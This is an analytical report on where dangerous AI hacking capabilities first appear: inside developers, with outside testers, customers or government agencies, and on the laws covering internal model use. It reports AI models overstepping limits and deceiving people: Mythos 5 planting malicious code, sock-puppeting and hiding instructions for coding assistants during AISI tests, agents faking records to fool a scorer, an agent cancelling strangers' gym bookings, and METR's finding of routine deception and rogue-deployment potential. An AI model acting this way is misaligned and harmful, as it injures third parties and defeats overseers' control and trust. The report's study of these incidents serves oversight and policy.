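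The general skill was not new, since Claude Mythos Preview had found unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers during Anthropic's tests months earlier. Customers had used models to find some even before that. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* describes how Sean Heelan, a security researcher, used o3 to find an unknown flaw in Linux in May 2025, about a month after the model's general release. His method had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1 to 50. Google's Big Sleep agent had found a real flaw in the database software SQLite in late 2024, so a developer had done this before Heelan, though not necessarily with an unreleased model.

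The PHP case therefore doesn't establish that customers were first to find flaws with AI, but it does show how little time defenders have once a capable model is on sale. In July, WordPress fixed two other serious flaws eight days after GPT-5.6 Sol's general release. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* reported that researchers at the security firm Searchlight Cyber used a version of that model to build a complete attack from those flaws. Searchlight Cyber withheld the technical details to give site owners time to update, but other people published attack code within hours.

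### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models before and after release. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, models it was testing attacked real people and organisations. AISI had given seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, with the developers' filters against hacking switched off. It had also given the models internet access to download tools, so none had to escape from a sandbox.

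AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project that it mistook for part of the challenge. It created fake accounts to vouch for the code, emailed the project's maintainers under invented names, and hid instructions for AI coding assistants that might read its messages. When someone warned that the code was malware, it posted a supportive comment from a second account, timed to look independent. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's security team noticed the activity because the model was sending data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

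Anthropic had offered Mythos 5 to selected partners 46 days before the test began. By then, its staff had also discovered the malicious package that Mythos 5 published during one of the company's own tests, so the model had first attacked public software during internal testing. The deception, however, was new. AISI had never before seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way without specific prompting.

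Incidents with outside testers are mixed evidence about the claim, but AISI's testing conditions were much closer to a developer's than to a customer's. The attacks did not surprise Willison, because AISI had disabled filters and used an open internet connection.

A later experiment suggests that models customers already had might have done the same in those conditions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all of these replays, even when it said, if asked separately, that this would harm a real person. When explicitly told not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 replays.

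Other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, also often attacked in situations they described as harmful. Customers could buy access to both before July, but normally not to a version without the filters. Few would have given a model a very hard hacking task and left it running unattended for days.

Outside testers can also find problems that a developer's tests miss. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, it reported that the model had gone beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a new test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On September 28, AISI reported that Astra made unauthorised attacks on outside software in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra also often recognised that it was in a simulation, which makes it harder to predict what it would do elsewhere.

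### The Zero Energy test

On December 1, 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. In earlier tests of this kind, AISI had planted a weak route for models to find. This time it planted none, so the models had to find their own (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
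|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | — | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking on September 1. The outside tester AISI evaluated the newer GPT-6.2 Astra between November 10 and 13, before its release, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI's results supported the rating OpenAI had already given, so AISI does not appear to have seen the ability first.

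The test also had several limits, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) summarises. Nobody was defending the network, the safeguards were off, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Irregular, the company that built Anthropic's hacking tests, was less impressed by GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could endanger real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

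Zero Energy had no internet connection, so the models could not affect a real system. The result is therefore not evidence against the claim. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face's network in July.

### Why release can bring out new abilities

More users mean more chances to see rare behaviour, as the earlier rate calculation showed. But the espionage campaign happened because people wanted to steal information from 30 organisations and were willing to lie to the model to do it. Anthropic's staff could have run any number of ordinary sessions without attempting anything similar.

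Customers also have knowledge that an AI developer may lack. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes a separate PHP project in which the firm gave Claude about 20 old reports of flaws in one risky PHP function and turned the results into a reusable search tool. The project uncovered a flaw that had been in PHP for 21 years. Anthropic's staff could have built the same tool only if they had thought to look there.

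Release also gives a model access to real systems that nobody thought to imitate in the developer's test network. Willison quotes an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 whose user was on a waiting list at an Australian gym. The agent found that the booking site let anyone cancel other people's reservations, and tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person at the top of the list.

Because of safeguards, customers usually get a more restricted model than staff do. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test set of attempts to get around its hacking restrictions, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and a determined attacker can keep rephrasing.

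A developer that publishes a model's weights loses even this control. AISI points out that anyone can then remove the safeguards and run copies that nobody monitors. Restricting one company's model also doesn't stop others from catching up. In September 2026, Anthropic's researchers tested GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, on a set of difficult hacking tasks. It took full control of the target program in 4% of trials. Mythos Preview did so in 6%, and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

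### How much does ability grow after release?

Better tools and prompts can greatly increase what a model achieves, but there is little good evidence on how much this happens after release. A clean test would measure the same model on its release day and again months later with the best tools available by then. Most published comparisons change both the model and the tools.

Tools alone can have a very large effect on a model's performance. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives the model a score of 62.7% on a test of abstract reasoning, using ARC Prize's standard software. With a different set-up, the same model scored 99.9% (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI advertised the higher score on launch day, so it had the better tools from the start, and the gain was not something customers discovered after release.

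Results in hacking are harder to interpret. DARPA, a US defence research agency, ran a competition for systems that find and fix software flaws by themselves. The finalists found 86% of the planted flaws in the final round, up from 37% a year earlier, according to Irregular. They had improved their tools, but they also had access to better models.

Mythos Preview also scored higher in AISI's tests, completing a simulated attack on a company in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. But the higher score came from a newer snapshot of the model, and with so few attempts the difference could easily be chance.

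AISI also acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have broken into Zero Energy with more time or different prompts. But developers have some of the best tools, and OpenAI and Google have both built specialised agents that look for software flaws. Gains in what a model can do after release put customers ahead only when they build something the developer has not already tried.

### Misuse and unprompted harm

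The cases suggest that where a harm first appears depends on its type. Customers tend to be first with deliberate misuse, because the criminals and states that want to misuse models are among them. Harm that nobody asked for has tended to come first from models inside a developer, where the strongest models run with fewer safeguards. After its own incident, AISI drew a similar distinction between people misusing public models and capable agents exceeding their instructions in research settings.

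| Case | Did anyone want the harm? | Who was running the model? | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's hostility, February 2023 | No, though some users provoked it | Microsoft, for the public | No |
| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | Yes | A customer | Yes |
| Break-in by Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | No | Its developer | Yes |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | No | Its developer | Mostly |
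| Deception of software maintainers, July 2026 | No | An outside tester | Partly |
| PHP flaws, August to October 2026 | The finders did not | Customers | Neither type |

Bing is the clearest exception, since the public saw behaviour that nobody had asked for. But Bing was a chatbot that could do little except talk, and the division may apply only to models that can act. The Hugging Face attack doesn't fit perfectly either, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, played a small part in it. The PHP researchers wanted to fix the flaws, so their work was neither misuse nor an accident, although the leak gave criminals something to use.

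The gym agent caused harm outside the developer, apparently without its user asking it to cancel anyone's place. This isn't another exception, because an early version of the same model had already done unprompted harm in Anthropic's January test.

The answer also depends on how the capability is defined. Customers were first, in 2025, if it means carrying out most of a break-in, but the earliest known case of a model deciding to break into a real system that nobody had chosen as a target happened inside Anthropic in 2026. People who disagree about who was first may agree on the facts but define the capability more broadly or narrowly.

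The pattern may also partly reflect where people have looked. Anthropic found the espionage campaign by monitoring its customers for misuse, but it discovered its own models' unprompted break-ins only by searching old test records. Few customers have a reason to search their records this way, so a customer's agent could have broken into something earlier without anyone noticing. Misuse by a developer's own staff could also have gone unreported, because a company has little incentive to announce it.

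## Do governments and armed forces get access any earlier?

Governments have sometimes had a frontier model before ordinary customers, but in the cases with usable dates, the developer's own staff already had it. Government testers come closest to getting access as early as staff, because companies give them some models before release. Early access for armed forces and intelligence agencies would weaken the claim about dangerous capabilities more than access for testers does, because they have stronger reasons than most customers to use such capabilities on real targets.

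### Testing before release

Government institutes test what models can do, usually on practice targets. In operational use, an agency instead applies a model to its own work, such as analysing intelligence or breaking into a foreign network.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does most of this testing. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Some of the models were still unreleased that May, but the total also includes tests of models already on sale, so it doesn't show how often CAISI tested a model before release.

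Developers frequently provide CAISI with versions that have reduced safeguards or none, so testers may see abilities that a customer's version would hide. Experts from other agencies can take part in the testing, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results for Claude Mythos Preview on April 13, 2026, six days after Anthropic announced the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The model failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. A month later, a newer snapshot completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Anthropic had to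 make the newer snapshot before it could share it, so the company again had access before its government testers.

AISI's account doesn't include the date it got the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to government organisations for testing and used their results in the risk assessment it published on April 7, so at least one government had the model by then. Anthropic's staff had been using it since February 24. If no government got it before the staff did, government testers were at most 42 days ahead of the partners in the limited release, and probably much less.

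Testers also use a model far less than the developer's staff do, so even with early access they are unlikely to be the first to see a behaviour that occurs once in a million sessions. AISI, for example, ran its Zero Energy hacking test on GPT-6.2 Astra between November 10 and 13, 2026, before OpenAI released the model. Testers' work also seldom touches real systems, although AISI's did in an incident in July.

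### The June 2026 order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directed US agencies to design a voluntary framework for early government access. Developers could give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The framework applies to "covered frontier models", whose hacking abilities exceed a certain threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

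The 30 days end at the limited release, so the government would get access before partners as well as the public. No company has to take part, and the order rules out using the framework to create a licensing requirement. But Mondaq suggests that companies may feel obliged to join because refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage their reputation.

The length of the window affects whether the government or company staff get access first. If Anthropic had given the government Mythos Preview for the full 30 days before April 7, officials would have had it from March 8, 12 days after staff. Officials had earlier considered a 90-day window, according to Mondaq. A 90-day window before April 7 would have started on January 7, 48 days before Anthropic gave its employees the first early version. To provide 90 days, Anthropic would have had to give the government an unfinished model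 before most employees could use it, or make its partners wait until at least May 25.

If a company gave employees a model only 30 days before partners, a government with 30 days' early access could start using it on the same day as the employees. The developer would still have run the model during training, but it would have had little or no time to learn from using it for ordinary work before the government started.

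The order doesn't restrict agencies to testing the models they get early. It mentions conditions on use but doesn't specify them. An agency could in principle start using a model operationally while private partners were still waiting for it. The NSA would be well placed to do this because it would help run the tests and has its own uses for a model that can hack.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. About 20 companies took part in the preview, which began on June 26. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved these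 companies, but OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government they were taking part.

OpenAI showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch, but it may not have let them use the models. CAISI tested the models further before the general release on July 9, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. A White House official denied that the government had given OpenAI approval, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)).

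Whatever its legal status, the request affected how long customers waited for the model, not how early officials could use it. OpenAI objected to making the process a permanent default because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, among others.

Fortune (2026) contrasted the request to OpenAI with the export controls that had forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline earlier in June. Those controls also caused parts of the NSA to lose access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

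### Military and intelligence use

Some of the best evidence on operational use comes from a lawsuit. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge ruled largely in its favour in August. The ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), lists undisputed facts about how the government had used Claude.

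The table compares the main reported uses with what is known about release and staff access.

| Use | Date | Was the model on general release? | How long staff had had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in US intelligence and defence agencies | From 2024 | Version not public | Unknown |
| Claude Gov | From March 2025 | No, only for national security users | Unknown |
| Claude in the raid to capture Nicolás Maduro | January 2026 | Version not public | Unknown |
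| Mythos Preview at the NSA | Reported April 19, 2026 | No, limited release since April 7 | 54 days by the report |
| Mythos Preview for offensive hacking at the NSA | Reported June 4, 2026 | No | 100 days by the report |
| Mythos 5 at the NSA | June 2026 | No, limited release since June 9 | Unknown, but staff had it before June 9 |

Anthropic customised its Claude Gov models for national security work. Anthropic says they refuse less often when handling classified material and are better at interpreting intelligence documents and cybersecurity data. Agencies had been using the models for about three months when Anthropic announced them in June 2025 (date from Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025).

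Anthropic must have run these models first, because it built and tested them. But it limits access to people working in classified environments, so its own employees probably never used them for ordinary work. Government users may therefore have been the first to put these versions to practical use. They didn't necessarily have a stronger model than Anthropic's staff, since the models were customised for specialised tasks.

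Two sources told Axios that the US military used Claude both to prepare for the raid to capture Maduro, Venezuela's leader, and during the raid itself (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026). The reporters couldn't confirm what Claude did. The military had previously used it to analyse satellite images and intelligence. Cuba and Venezuela both reported that dozens of their soldiers and security personnel had died in the raid.

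The raid could count against the claim, depending on what Claude did and which version the Pentagon used. If the model only summarised reports or sorted images, it used ordinary skills in a deadly setting. If it broke into Venezuelan networks, a customer was using a dangerous capability in the same month as the earliest known break-in by a Claude model inside Anthropic. Anthropic was already testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that January, so it had a newer model than the Pentagon unless the Pentagon also had an unreleased one.

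TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* mentions a March report that the Pentagon had also used Claude before and during the war with Iran. That report raises the same questions about what the model did and which version the Pentagon used.

Less detail is available about operations involving other companies' models. OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to give military users access without many of the usual safeguards, but Axios could not tell whether the military used any of their models in Venezuela. Scientific American reported that OpenAI announced a deal covering classified military networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. These agreements suggest that agencies intended to use the models, but they don't show when any particular use took place.

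### Mythos at the NSA

The NSA was using Mythos Preview by April 19, despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). One source said the agency was among the roughly 40 organisations that had received the model. Most of the others were using it to search their own systems for flaws, but how the NSA was using it was unclear. Since Anthropic gave these organisations access through Project Glasswing, the NSA probably got the model at about the same time as private partners.

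In June, Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. This appears to have been a misunderstanding. A US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified systems within hours during an authorised security exercise, though this account rests on that one unnamed official. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, pointed out that finding a flaw that quickly is not the same as exploiting it.

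The exercise used real systems, so it was closer to real use than a test on a simulated network. But the model had already shown this ability in Anthropic's own tests. The NSA used the model on more sensitive targets, with permission, and nobody has reported any damage.

On June 4, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. The newspaper said about six Anthropic engineers had been placed inside the agency and were helping to adapt the model to specialised tasks. Its sources expected the model to be useful for getting into Chinese or Iranian networks, but didn't know whether the engineers were assisting with active operations.

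It is therefore unclear whether the NSA had used Mythos to attack anyone by then. If it had, this might have been the first time such a capable hacking model was used against a defended foreign target. The attack would also be hard to classify as internal or external use if Anthropic's engineers had helped the NSA, its customer, to run it.

### Could a classified system be further ahead?

The best argument against the usual order is that a government might have a dangerous system that no company has. Intelligence agencies hold secret data, employ expert hackers and collect software flaws that nobody else knows about. They could also build software around a commercial model to make it much better at attacking networks. A state-sponsored Chinese group did something similar in 2025 with Claude, which was already on sale.

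Secrecy could keep even a model's developer from knowing how it is used. In January 2026, the Pentagon's terms for Claude allowed offensive cyber operations, and according to the ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit, the company can't directly see how the military uses its models. Claude Gov has a monitor that assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene. An intelligence agency could have used Claude in a break-in before January 2026 without Anthropic finding out.

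Some of the government's actions suggest it had no obvious substitute for company models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to use emergency powers to make the company supply it without restrictions. The NSA adopted Mythos Preview while its parent department was trying to cut Anthropic off. Parts of the agency lost access in June, which threatened to disrupt some of their work.

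This evidence is only suggestive. Hegseth also said the department had many other suppliers. Agencies divide secret work between units, so the analysts who relied on Mythos might not have known about a better system elsewhere. An agency could also use a company's model for routine searches and save its own system for a few valuable targets.

What public silence about such a system would prove depends on how hard it would be to hide. Let d be the chance that it would have become public by now if it existed. Silence then changes the odds that it exists as follows:

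new odds = old odds × (1 - d)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a secret system exists. If such a system would have had an 80% chance of becoming public, hearing nothing about it lowers that estimate to about 5%. If the chance of it becoming public was 10%, the estimate falls only to about 18%.

Training a frontier model from scratch would probably be harder for a state to hide than adapting an existing one. It would need tens of thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and researchers whose absence the leading companies would notice. Adapting an existing model to secret data needs far fewer people and much less computing power. Agencies used Claude Gov for about three months before the public heard of it, even though its maker wanted to advertise it. A lack of public reports would therefore be fair evidence against a secret general-purpose model far ahead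 of the companies' own, but very weak evidence against a specialised hacking system built on one of theirs.

A secret system might not be a frontier model. A program that only finds flaws in one kind of industrial controller could be extremely dangerous even if it couldn't write an essay. The claim concerns general-purpose models, so it could be true even if a government had built a narrow weapon first.

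### The order of access

The developer's staff usually get access to a model first, then government testers, then partners, customers and armed forces. Mythos Preview fits this order best, although some outside pilot users may have had the model before any government tester did.

Government agencies do not always get early access. Nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the White House was still negotiating its use in federal agencies, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). On April 21, the US agency that helps protect power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure from hackers still had no access (Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)), two weeks after private companies had begun using the model. National security users, however, had Claude Gov, a version of Claude that ordinary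 customers never got.

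## What can outsiders find out about internal use?

Outsiders can find out little beyond what developers choose to publish. The fullest outside examination so far came from METR, which got four companies to give it access to their internal models in early 2026. California and the European Union already require some reporting related to internal use, and New York and Illinois will do so in January 2027, but most of these reports go to officials in confidence.

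### METR's look inside four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report assesses AI companies over the period from February 16 to March 16, 2026. It covers the strongest models they had at the time, how they used and monitored AI internally, and how fast they were progressing. Most outside testing examines one model shortly before its release. Such testing misses models kept for internal use, and may examine others only after staff have used them for weeks. METR therefore designed its assessment to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model.

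METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could reveal. They saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but, unlike under some earlier arrangements, had no right to approve it.

METR found that internal agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations, known as rogue deployments, but not make them robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. They could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, as long as the results were easy to check, but they were much weaker at stealth and strategic judgement.

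On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. In the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, models also broke rules to complete tasks and, as far as anyone could tell, were not pursuing a hidden plan.

Companies could withdraw silently, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies could also redact non-public information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it considered the missing material highly relevant. It stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

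METR's need for good relations with the companies also influenced the report. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so the public learned something about the industry but not which company had the weakest monitoring. One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right while participation is voluntary, although METR's control over the final text was an improvement.

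The report appeared on May 19, 64 days after the assessment period ended. METR expected the risk to grow within months, so its reassuring finding was already becoming outdated when the public read it. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Its November assessment of Anthropic was not that exercise, because it covered one company and examined how fast AI progress was accelerating.

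### What the law requires

The table shows the position on December 5, 2026.

| Law | In force? | Regular reports on internal use | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Every three months, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
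| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 1, 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Every three months, to the state's emergency management agency | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Yes, with enforcement since August 2026 | No fixed schedule | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The three state laws share most of their wording, which comes from the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It covers developers as soon as they start training such a model, even if they never release it. Most duties concerning internal use apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

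A large developer in California must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, such as a hacking operation by the National Security Agency.

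In the framework, the developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally", and how it protects unreleased weights from theft, including by insiders.

The developer must then send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies the state in writing of another reasonable schedule. They are exempt from California's public records law, and officials can read them only if they need to.

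Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. Developers can be fined for failing to report an incident, making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or failing to follow their own frameworks. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the fine.

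The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is somewhat stricter. Reports are due every three months unless the state agrees to another schedule. A large developer must also file a statement identifying itself, its owners and its contacts before developing or operating a frontier model in New York. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

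Illinois goes further by requiring outside audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that large developers must publish a framework from 2028 and hire an independent auditor each year to check that they comply with the framework requirements. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed gives auditors access to unredacted material, but the company can stop them from copying or removing it. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days. The summaries of internal risk have no separate start date, so they appear to be due from 2027.

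The June 2026 US order on early government access to models is voluntary and does not replace any of these duties.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. The Commission gained the power to demand information, get access to models and order recalls a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or another method to show that they comply.

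The code has some of the most specific wording on internal use. Delaney and colleagues point out that signatories must tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model, including any use to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Signatories must also assess whether a model can automate AI research, and protect against insider threats, including models that try to copy themselves out of the company.

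BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that a developer must give the AI Office this detailed report before placing a model on the market. The weakness is that months of internal use could come first. For a model that stays internal, Kwon and Casper found that regulators mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety processes, plus reports of any serious incidents.

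It is debatable whether the Act covers purely internal models. Pistillo set out the case on each side. Building on that work, Kwon and Casper note that the Act covers AI systems a company puts into service "for own use". An explanatory passage also treats a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. But the Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before release. Kwon and Casper think that using a model to speed up commercial AI development should not count as scientific research. If they are right, the detailed report might be required for some internal models too, but the boundaries were untested when they wrote in January 2026.

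The code's incident reporting rules are stricter than California's. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the problem, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

### What the rules miss

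Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in these laws: unclear scope, checks that can't keep up with changing models, and regulators' dependence on what companies tell them.

California and New York expect companies to review the risks before using a model extensively internally, but neither state defines "extensively." It could refer to how many employees use the model, how many sessions they run or how much the company relies on the results. Anthropic's 24-hour check with a small group probably wasn't extensive use, and access for most employees probably was. But a company that widens access a little each week may never reach an obvious point at which the review is due.

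Internal models also change between reports. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then spends February retraining it on the company's code and connecting it to new tools. Each change may look minor, and the company decides which changes are large enough to matter. By the next summary, the model could be much more capable than the version assessed in January.

The most serious gap is verification. California and New York officials receive summaries without the underlying test results or incident records, and the laws provide no independent way to check the summaries. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicine, where companies submit detailed trial plans before testing begins. Illinois's audit requirement, which came after their paper, will help from 2028, but an audit can confirm that a company followed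 its own framework without showing that the framework was good enough.

Regulators also can't ask about a model they have never heard of. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let the government demand a developer's code, training data and weights. But the bill's ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only when the developer made the model available to others, so a company could run a powerful internal model for years without anyone noticing that it had broken the law. Officials in New York and Illinois learn from registration which companies to ask, but not which models those companies have.

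California's law defines four types of critical safety incident, which leave out much of what has gone wrong so far. Three require death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

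Claude Mythos Preview's disguised second attempt to gain permissions seems to meet the first part of that definition. But Anthropic judged that catastrophic risk from the model remained low, so it could argue that it didn't have to report the attempt. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, and the investigators thought the agents' fake records were meant to fool an automated scorer. So OpenAI could argue that this break-in, the most serious known by AI, also fell outside the definition. The break-in seems to fit the EU's category of a serious cybersecurity breach better.

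Reporting deadlines also help little if nobody notices the incident, since California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers it. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January 2026 case in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside machine, so even a reportable incident of that kind could have gone unreported until August.

A company that sells nothing may be exempt from the regular reports. A start-up could raise billions from investors, train a frontier model and use it only for its own research. With revenue below $500 million, it would not count as a large developer, so California would not require it to provide a framework or summaries of internal risk, though it would still have to report critical incidents. This is an odd result for rules about internal use, because outsiders know least about a company with no customers.

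Employees can fill some of these gaps. California bars developers from punishing staff who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. A programmer without those duties who sees an agent steal a password would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

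### What companies promise

Companies had made some commitments about internal risks before these laws. Sixteen of them agreed at an AI summit in Seoul to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release and, where appropriate, during training. Delaney and colleagues cite similar passages in the leading developers' safety policies:

| Company | Policy | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
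| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 | A capability threshold called "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Examples of safeguards for important internal uses in which a model might undermine human control |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Safeguards that should withstand malicious people inside or outside the company, as well as misaligned models |

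These passages concern how a company manages danger. They don't promise to tell the public when staff start using a stronger model.

The state laws give such policies some force, because a company can now be fined for breaking its own published framework. But the laws set no minimum standard for what the framework must contain, so a company that promises little is less likely to be fined than one that promises a lot. A California developer can also weaken its framework and wait up to 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The $1 million fine is also small, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

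### What companies could disclose

Two proposals from April 2026 would give outsiders more information. Charnock and colleagues drew up a list of questions for companies about the models they use for sensitive internal work. The questions cover capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. They include whether agents usually run for seconds, minutes, hours or days without a person steering them, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Others are whether the company has tried to make its models fool its monitors, how many employees have access, and what those employees are forbidden to do.

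Companies already disclose some details of internal use when it suits them. OpenAI has described using its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. Anthropic reported that staff estimated an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview. But companies choose which facts to disclose, so outsiders can't easily compare them.

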